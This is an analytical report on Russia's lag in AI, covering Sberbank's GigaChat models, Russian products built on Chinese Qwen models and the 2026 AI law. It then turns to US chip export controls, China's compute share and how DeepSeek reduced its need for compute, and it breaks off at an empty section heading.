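In November 2026, despite the high price of Nvidia servers in Russia, Sberbank released the largest language model that any Russian company had trained. Most of its main domestic competitors build on a Chinese model. Russia's best models have improved quickly but remain well behind the leading foreign ones. Many of the people who might have closed the gap now live abroad.

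### Russia's position before the invasion

Before the war, Yandex competed with Google in search and Kaspersky Lab sold antivirus software around the world, but Russian software companies ran on foreign hardware. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* cites estimates that Russian customers spent about 300 billion rubles a year on IT infrastructure around 2014, with roughly 90 percent going to foreign vendors. Russian AI had a tiny share of the world market, and Moscow researchers already considered it behind in 2020.

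This earlier lag is hard to express in months and subtract from today's. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, and most of the tests and rankings that people now use to compare models came later. Any lag measured since then includes some that would have developed anyway, because American companies began to spend far more on AI than any Russian company could.

### What the rankings measure

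On the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ranked higher. This is a poor result, since Russian companies should have an advantage in their own language. But one developer can have several models on the list, so the 24 models ahead may have come from far fewer companies. The gap between first and 25th could also represent a few months of progress or more than a year. The ranking predates both of Sberbank's main releases of 2026.

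Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries for 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The ranking, published in November 2025, covers a country's whole AI sector, combining research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy, so one much better model from one bank would barely change it.

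Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised over $6 billion. The Russian figure excludes what Sberbank and Yandex spend from their own revenue. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, at least 50 times the venture total. By comparison, four American technology companies expected to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, although that figure covers much more than AI hardware.

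Stanford's index includes investment, so the lack of venture funding is probably one reason for Russia's low rank and isn't separate evidence of decline.

### The GigaChat models of 2026

Tests of individual models better show what Russian developers can do. Sberbank released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on July 6, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). The model's information page, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, compares it with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Over 15 tests, GigaChat averaged 60.1 points and DeepSeek 61.0, while Sberbank's previous flagship averaged 46.2. GigaChat was much weaker than DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 2, which asks a model to complete tasks through a computer's command line, scoring 13.5 percent to DeepSeek's 29.2. Several of the other tests were in Russian, and GigaChat outscored DeepSeek on some of those.

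GigaChat 4 followed on November 26. It has 708 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the computation needed to train and run it. The table gives Sberbank's results in percent, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* and by Faisal (2026) in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*.

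| Test | Task | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | GigaChat 4 | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software errors | 64.7 | 80.9 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 30.3 | 71.3 | DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8; GLM-5.3: 71.7; Mistral Large 4: 77.8 |
| HLE | Hard academic questions | – | 23.9 | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4 |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | – | 35.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3 |

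GigaChat 4 is close to good foreign models on short coding tasks but far behind on academic knowledge and long projects. The DeepSWE result looks especially bad because Flash is DeepSeek's smaller line. An earlier Flash model had 284 billion parameters, well under half of GigaChat 4's total. Sberbank also omitted Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, two of the strongest open-weight models, from its comparison.

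GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's scores are higher in the November comparison than on its own July page, where it got 42.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The July scores are for a version that answers immediately, and the November scores are probably for the version that reasons first. Comparing 3.5 Ultra's lower July scores with the next release's higher scores would greatly exaggerate Sberbank's progress.

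By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Sberbank aimed to train GigaChat 4, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 5 trillion trillion operations (6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion). At 20 percent of their rated output, 1,000 H100s would finish in less than five months, using 144,000 chip-days. This estimate leaves out experiments, failed attempts and the later stages of training, all of which can take a lot of computing. Even so, a few thousand gray-market chips would have been enough to train GigaChat 4, though not to compete with the largest American companies. A single late stage of training Reflection AI's Beam took 294,000 chip-days on much more powerful chips.

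Sberbank probably got newer chips after the ban. It trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in an 8-bit number format that Nvidia first built into the H100 generation, and the H100 began shipping months after the invasion. The Reuters report that Russia trains its models on prewar supercomputers is therefore probably incomplete.

Money was less of an obstacle. Experts cited in Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) estimated that GigaChat 4 cost 4 to 6 billion rubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million) to develop. This is about what the federal government planned to spend on AI in all of 2024.

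### Was Russia six months behind?

In September 2025, Russian industry leaders estimated that the country was about six months behind its global competitors in AI, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), which summarizes a Kommersant article. The leaders did not specify a competitor or a test. Maxim Malyshev, who runs a Russian digital agency, told Kommersant that Russia was "significantly lagging" because it had started later and had less computing power and training data.

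The July 2026 results offer only limited support for the six-month claim. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra nearly matched the average score of DeepSeek V3.2, which was released seven months earlier, at the start of December 2025. But GigaChat scored less than half as much on Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek was not the world leader. GigaChat took longer to match a leading American model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4 did. The two companies may have run the test differently, so the comparison is approximate.

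A year is a reasonable estimate of the lag on short coding tasks in late 2026. The lag is probably longer for work that needs broad knowledge or many hours, and it was probably longer in 2025. The flagship that Sberbank replaced in July 2026 solved 8.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.8 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. The industry's claim was therefore too optimistic for models that Russians trained themselves, though it is easier to defend for the models that Russian companies were selling, because many of those came from China.

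### Russian products built on Chinese models

Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, adjusts these numbers until the model can predict text well. Developers who start from an open-weight model skip that stage and go straight to training the model further on Russian texts and teaching it to follow instructions.

The independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models in 2026 and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

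| Russian model | Company | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sberbank | Random numbers |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | Mobile operator MTS | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Online retailer Wildberries | A Qwen model |

Yandex openly states in its documentation, quoted by bne IntelliNews, that a full training cycle takes an order of magnitude less time when it starts from Qwen's parameters rather than random ones. T-Bank similarly estimates that building on existing models saves up to 90 percent of the cost, according to The Russia Program.

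Russian customers can thus use models nearly as good as recent Chinese ones, even though most of the companies selling these models have not shown that they could train one. The quality of Alice AI mostly reflects Alibaba's training ability rather than Russia's. GigaChat, by contrast, can make Russian users look worse off than they are. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that it failed fairly basic tasks, but its users could switch to a model built on Qwen. Russians also subscribe to ChatGPT by paying middlemen or using bank cards issued in Kazakhstan or Armenia.

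Sources disagree about whether Sberbank trained its GigaChat models from scratch. The Russia Program cites reports that Sberbank's models, like Yandex's, are retrained Chinese ones. Sberbank's *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview* says the model was "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on the bank's own texts, and a newspaper's tests support this. Sberbank also published intermediate versions of GigaChat 4 from its training, which makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the model was built from another model's parameters. The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies can adapt models but cannot train them from scratch is probably wrong for Sberbank, though it may be right for most others.

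Sberbank borrowed part of GigaChat 4's design from DeepSeek. Of the 64 layers that determine which parts of a text the model takes into account, 16 use a method DeepSeek published. This is a weaker dependence than Yandex's. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Sberbank would keep its trained model and the methods it already uses, but it would have to find further improvements elsewhere.

Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support within months of the invasion, but nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. The risk for Yandex is losing access to future versions. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen's parameters, Alice AI would still work but would soon be outdated, and replacing it could cost ten times as much as the last update. Russian companies are only a few of Qwen's many users, so they have little influence over what Alibaba publishes. A Chinese model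 can also bring Chinese censorship, which adding Russian training data may not fully remove.

### The people who left

Russian officials have acknowledged that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and have not returned. The figure covers all IT work, of which AI research is a small part, and it may include programmers who moved abroad but still work remotely for Russian employers.

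Anna Fedosova, a former Russian technology worker who founded a start-up in Prague, estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers have left Russia. She knows the industry, but the Journal's article gives no method for the estimate, and "most talented" could mean a few dozen people or several thousand. Because she emigrated herself, her contacts probably also include an unusually large share of emigrants. Her remark that top AI engineers are very difficult to hire in Russia is more reliable because employers can observe this directly.

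GigaChat's progress is some evidence against the highest estimates of the damage. Sberbank still had a team that could redesign its model, make it about 40 percent smaller and raise its average score by 14 points. Either fewer of the best people left than estimated, or a fairly small team can do this work when foreign researchers publish so many of their methods. The second explanation is at least as likely, and it would mean that emigration harmed original research more than it harmed GigaChat's development.

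Emigration will also be difficult to reverse. The Labor Ministry expects Russia to be short more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. Even if all 100,000 people who left in 2022 returned, they would fill at most a quarter of that gap. The UN's World Intellectual Property Organization ranks Russia 28th in human capital and research but only 62nd in knowledge and technology outputs, which suggests the country has trouble using the skilled people it still has.

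### The July 2026 AI law and military use

Putin signed Russia's first AI law on July 26, 2026. It covers models with more than a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. A Russian company must control a sovereign model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully. A national model may include foreign open-source components. Both must run in Russian data centers and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government can require certain sectors to use only these models.

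The national category legally permits dependence on China. Antipov wrote in June that Sberbank fitted the sovereign category and Yandex the national one. But Sberbank's position is not entirely secure, because a sovereign model may use only domestic components, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), and the rules will have to specify whether DeepSeek's published method counts as a foreign component.

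Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that approved developers will receive state support, including access to state data for training, and may train on publicly available copyrighted works without permission. CNews reported in August that far from all AI companies will qualify. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, argued that the law would cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and increase Russia's lag. A guaranteed market would give the two companies steadier income but no chips, and it would give them less reason to match foreign models.

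It is too early to measure the law's effect. Developers' obligations begin on March 1, 2027, and models already in use by then are exempt from any sector-wide ban until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The values check may make models refuse more questions. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that already found high refusal rates in GigaChat and YandexGPT. Such refusals make a model less useful for research on politics or history but should hardly affect its coding.

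Sberbank also hopes to sell AI to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that cannot afford to build their own. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but cheaper and easier to adapt. The aim has changed since 2019, when the government wanted a larger share of the world market. Sberbank is now looking for buyers who will accept a weaker model in return for more control over it.

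The shift toward security work is harder to document. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the values rule comes from a military doctrine that has treated the shaping of collective identity as a battlefield since at least 2014. This account of the law's origin is plausible and draws on articles in the Defense Ministry's main journal, but it does not show that researchers or chips moved to military projects. A March 2026 draft of the law exempted defense, state security and law enforcement, according to www1.ru (2026). The police and prosecutors already use AI widely, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford finds it in nearly every stage of Russian criminal justice, including predictive policing and mass facial recognition.

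Military research is largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI engineers now work on weapons. Military and civilian projects probably compete little for hardware, since the Nvidia modules found in Russian weapons could not train GigaChat. Engineers are easier to reassign, and an image recognition specialist who works on drone targeting is no longer available for civilian projects.

### Separating the causes

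The chip ban, the largest wave of emigration and the loss of foreign investors all happened in 2022, so we cannot tell from Russia's overall record since then how much harm each one did. Comparing Russian companies with each other is more informative.

Sberbank and T-Bank faced the same chip ban and shortage of engineers, yet only Sberbank trained its large model from scratch. T-Bank said it used Qwen because of cost. A 90 percent saving would also tempt a company in a country without sanctions, so Russia's use of Chinese models is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Sanctions do raise the price of servers, which makes training from scratch less attractive.

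For Sberbank itself, computing power is probably a tighter limit than talent. Its weak results in academic knowledge are what one would expect from a company that can't train at its competitors' scale, though poorer training data could have the same effect. More chips alone would not solve the problem, because utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centers. Estimates of Russia's total data center capacity range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, while xAI's US campus near Memphis already runs at 1.3.

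Isolation from capital has a more distinct effect because it mainly hurts start-ups. Sberbank can pay for a $70 million model from its profits, but a start-up could not raise that much in a market with $30 million of venture funding. A Moscow AI executive told the Journal that isolation also keeps companies from growing beyond their fairly small domestic market. Both problems would remain even if Nvidia resumed sales to Russia.

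The effect of war spending is the hardest to isolate. Russia spent 0.94 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, against China's 2.6 percent, and the Atlantic Council links the weakening of Russia's research base to cuts in civilian research and the emigration of scientists. If a laboratory loses both its grant and its best researcher in the same year, observers cannot tell which loss mattered more.

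Russia would probably not have become a leader in AI even without the war. Mistral, a French company with legal access to Nvidia's chips and to foreign investors, scored only 6.5 percentage points higher than Russia's GigaChat 4 on Terminal-Bench. This is only one test, but it suggests that part of Russia's lag comes from disadvantages shared by nearly every country except the United States and China.

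## US chip controls and the gap between Chinese and American models

Most Russian AI products start from Chinese models, whose developers have lacked legal access to the best American chips since October 2022. These developers can pay foreign suppliers, raise capital and hire from a large pool of engineers at home much more easily than Russian companies can, so their case shows more clearly what happens when a rich AI sector loses one input. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to China, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American models.

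### What each rule did to legal supply

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's, and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, just met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has a 400-gigabyte link, and then with the H800, a similarly modified H100. The rule therefore made it harder to connect chips into large clusters but hardly limited the rated compute that Chinese companies could buy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts about 790,000 A800s and H800s in China.

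In October 2023, the Commerce Department stopped using the speed of links between chips as a test in its export controls. This ended sales to China of Nvidia's A800 and H800, whose slower links had kept them within the earlier limits. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's rated computing speed but faster memory. That made it poor for training but quite good for running finished models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text one token at a time.

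In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, but Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

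| Date | Decision | Effect on legal supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts fast chips with fast links | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | US drops the link threshold | The weaker H20 replaces them |
| April 2025 | US requires a license for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 | Few sales, because Beijing discourages them |
| December 2025 | US decides to allow the H200 | None for several months |
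| May 2026 | US has approved H200 sales | Sales stall in China |
| August 2026 | China admits its first H200s | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping | No further sales in its forecast |

### The H200 and the position in December 2026

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, followed in January with a rule that provides for case-by-case review. Exporters must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the chip production available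 to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers.

Few H200s reached China for half a year. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began admitting H200s in August under its own import licenses, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Even a company that used its full allowance would therefore have added fewer than 50,000 chips in the mainland.

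Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Before the controls, China had provided 20 to 25 percent of the company's total revenue. But that total was about $6 billion a quarter in late 2022, so $2.4 billion in legal sales is probably more than Nvidia was earning in China then. China's share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster.

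At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, about fifteen times the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. Some of the H200s may be outside mainland China.

It is not clear which government did more to end these sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the site that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. Nvidia was also under pressure at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, resigned in November amid questions about chip smuggling. He was back in the job by December 3, when senators questioned him about the smuggling issue. Nvidia could resume sales only if both governments let it.

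The Commerce Department also tightened American rules in November. Besides limiting what Russian and Chinese companies can rent abroad, its new rule requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

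### China's share of the world's compute

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, including the chips China made itself. Yet Chinese companies own an estimated 5 percent or slightly more. Both figures can be correct because the 10 percent is based on where compute went and the 5 percent on who owns it. Chips in China that belong to a foreign company, a university or a local government could count toward the 10 percent but not the 5. Ownership estimates also tend to rely on purchases by large, well-documented companies, while smaller owners probably hold much of China's hardware. Smuggled chips are hard to count either way, and neither figure measures how much compute Chinese companies can use, since they also rent chips abroad.

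Counting chips instead of compute makes the gap look much smaller. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s, each with 15 percent of the compute of an H100, so together they are equivalent to only 285,000 H100s. Another 1.9 million are Huawei chips, each equivalent to between a third and three quarters of an H100. The A800s and H800s are each equivalent to between a third of an H100 and a full one. China's whole stock is therefore equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100s. This range may be too high, because CSIS assumed H20 deliveries that the April 2025 limit interrupted.

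### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, so a lag like this has causes other than export controls.

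Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. This is longer than Raschka's figure partly because a three-year average includes periods when Chinese models were further behind. The gap also depends on the skill measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

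| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model with public proprietary models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese with American models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |

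The last row comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models' 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, because open models' progress depends partly on methods that closed developers found first.

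The measured lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark suits a particular era. Once the leading models approach the maximum score on an old test, they have little room to improve, and followers seem to catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still consider two of the newest Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of much of the coding work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

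None of these measures includes unreleased models. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its model after one month. If the public lag is three months, the real lag is six. The measures can also overstate the lag, since Raschka's figure covers only open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. American companies are probably holding back more, because the leading American laboratories are known to have stronger models than the ones they sell.

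Even six months is a short lag for a country with a seventh of America's compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, McGuire puts the growth of compute for leading training runs at 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory whose training runs were always a seventh as large as the leader's would trail by more than sixteen months. Chinese laboratories must be concentrating their chips on a few training runs, using chips missing from the national figures, copying what others have discovered, or getting better results from the same amount of compute. They probably do all of these to some degree, but the last is the best documented.

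### How DeepSeek reduced its need for compute

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and described the training in a detailed technical report. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called "experts", plus one that is always active. For each token, a router selects the eight of the 256 likely to be most useful, so only 37 billion parameters are used.

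The rule of thumb used for GigaChat 4 gives an estimate of the computation saved. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 38 trillion trillion operations, more than eleven times as many. V3 scored higher on most of the tests in DeepSeek's comparison.

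DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take half the memory and can double the speed. But 8 bits cannot represent very large and very small values together, so small ones may round to zero. To preserve accuracy, DeepSeek gave each block of numbers its own scaling factor and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format.

DeepSeek dealt separately with the H800's slow links between chips. Experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to be sent to its chosen experts and back. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this traffic, and had chips calculate while data was in transit. It also avoided splitting single layers across several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.

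DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for just under two months, a total of 2.79 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million, which newspapers often gave as the cost of the model. But DeepSeek did not rent its chips by the hour, and its report explicitly says the figure covers only the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations, not because the chips were used unusually efficiently. They achieved about 17 percent of their rated 8-bit output, less than the 20 percent that Nvidia's engineers found in their own clusters.

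Running a model on long texts also takes a lot of memory, because a standard model stores "keys" and "values" for every earlier token and looks back at them to write the next one. With V3's dimensions (128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers), it would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses these to 576 and reconstructs what it needs. Across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this cuts storage from about 4 megabytes per token to 70 kilobytes. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 7 gigabytes instead of 400, and an H800 has only 80. Other developers had also found ways to reduce this storage, so V3's advantage over models that use them is smaller. Llama 3.1, for example, needs about seven times as much memory per token as V3.

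The later V3.2 model also reduces computation. A small component uses little compute to score all earlier tokens, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, or about one in 62 in a text of 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek saved compute in a third place, the training that teaches a model to reason. The standard method trains a second large network to estimate how good each partial answer is. DeepSeek dropped that network and instead has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones.

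### Did scarcity cause these advances?

Some of DeepSeek's work was clearly a response to the controls. The October 2022 rule had slowed the link between chips, and a company with H100s would have had much less reason to spend months working around it. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2.

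The larger savings are harder to attribute to chip scarcity. Researchers at Google, which makes its own AI chips, published the modern form of the mixture-of-experts design in 2017. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for customers limited only by their budgets. Compute is among the largest costs of any AI company, so American companies also benefit from a method that halves the need for it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, mostly through work done outside China.

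Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 fit the usual fall in cost, which he put at about fourfold a year. He judged V3 about as good as American models seven to ten months older, so a two- to threefold saving would need no special explanation. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, but his point about timing is sound. Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 exaggerates how unusual V3 was, because Meta deliberately chose a simple design over more economical ones.

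Chip scarcity alone is not enough to produce more efficient methods. Russian developers have been shorter of chips than Chinese developers since 2022, yet Sberbank borrowed an attention method from DeepSeek. Besides a shortage of chips, DeepSeek had strong engineers, a rich parent company and about 10,000 A100s that the parent had bought before the ban. It had fewer chips than its American rivals at the time, but the H800s it used to train V3 calculate as fast as H100s.

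The chip shortage therefore probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on and how urgently. It may have brought some methods forward by months, but they probably would have been developed anyway. Because DeepSeek published them, American companies could use the same methods with many more chips.

### The case that the controls slow China

McGuire argues that compute is the only input in which the United States is clearly ahead, since China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If that is right, the controls protect the whole American lead. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, and McGuire attributes the difference mainly to the shortage of chips. Huawei could not make up the shortage, even on generous assumptions about its output.

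The paper also estimates what lifting the controls would do. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Divided among four companies, they would have allowed each to build a data center almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest then operating. Nvidia's actual third-quarter sales, at $30,000 a chip, came to less than 3 percent of that number. So we can't infer from the Chinese models of 2026 what would have happened if three million chips had arrived.

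Beijing kept out most H200 chips after Washington offered them, even though they are much better than the H20s it had earlier refused to import. This casts doubt on McGuire's judgment that the earlier refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Either Beijing was negotiating for more than the H200, or it was willing to accept a slower AI sector to help its chipmakers. In the second case, China is choosing part of its present chip shortage, and that part would remain if the US lifted its controls.

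CSIS expects the controls to matter later rather than now. It argues that national totals are misleading because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and the largest clusters at the time of writing had about 100,000. China could match that, and perhaps several times that, by pooling the chips it had. But if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030, pooling will no longer work. By the estimate above, a training run on one million H100e would use between 40 and 85 percent of all the AI compute that CSIS projected for China at the end of 2025.

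This would explain why China's lag in models is so much shorter than its lag in compute, but it also makes the argument hard to test before Chinese developers hit the wall. CSIS itself lists ways they might avoid it, including training across several data centers and using algorithms that need less compute. Pooling chips is also harder than the argument implies, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek compete and each wants its own.

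Public measures do not show the lag between Chinese and American models growing, as it should if the controls were already slowing Chinese capability year after year. Raschka's figure of three months in December 2026 is below Epoch AI's lowest for the earlier period, although the two use different tests. Supporters of the controls can reply that China might have drawn level or moved ahead with unlimited chips, and that the full effect comes late because Chinese companies bought H800s legally until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and chips stay useful for years. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the controls are slowing the growth of Chinese capability. The record so far supports a large effect on compute and a small, possibly temporary one on the best models.

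The controls' effect on everyday use is easier to see. A company can train a good model with a few thousand chips and still not have enough to serve everyone who wants to use it. In February 2025, weeks after its models became famous, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers because it did not have enough servers.

### The case against relying on chip controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for three reasons. The first is that smugglers and intermediaries get around the controls. The second is that progress comes increasingly from better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models, with DeepSeek as the main example. The third is that countries benefit from AI by putting it to use, and smaller models trained on ordinary chips are often good enough for that.

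The smuggling argument shows that enforcement is poor, which could equally be a reason to improve it. It also partly conflicts with the argument about algorithms. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centers abroad, on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned for export to China. The site gives little evidence, but if the report is even partly true, Chinese laboratories have kept up with the help of the best American hardware, and their success is weaker evidence that they can do without it.

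The DeepSeek example also proves less than Chatham House suggests because efficiency multiplies the value of whatever chips a company has. If a new method makes every chip three times as productive, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 200,000 more and a company with 10,000 gains the equivalent of 20,000 more, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. The smaller company catches up only if extra compute eventually stops bringing much improvement, or if it finds better methods and keeps them to itself, whereas DeepSeek has published its methods.

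Chatham House is more convincing about the inconsistency of US policy. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again, and then allowed a chip six times as powerful. In November it tightened the rules on data centers abroad. Allied governments and chip suppliers cannot plan around this. Chinese buyers face the same uncertainty. Even those that prefer Nvidia have good reason to invest in an alternative when the next shipment may not come, so a three-month ban can push customers away for longer than it lasts.

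The controls also cost American companies sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on foreign data centers to reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports, or 10 to 14 percent of a year's sales at the latest quarter's rate. The loss may be smaller because, while chips are this scarce, those that China doesn't get usually go to other buyers. Technopolis News also reports that Nvidia has a backlog of orders from other customers.

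Chatham House wants to keep the chip controls and add limits on the largest training runs, checks on who rents computing power in the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask advanced models to do. The November rule includes part of the proposed cloud checks. The restrictions on users would have little effect on China, because anyone can download its best models.

### The turn toward efficiency and adoption

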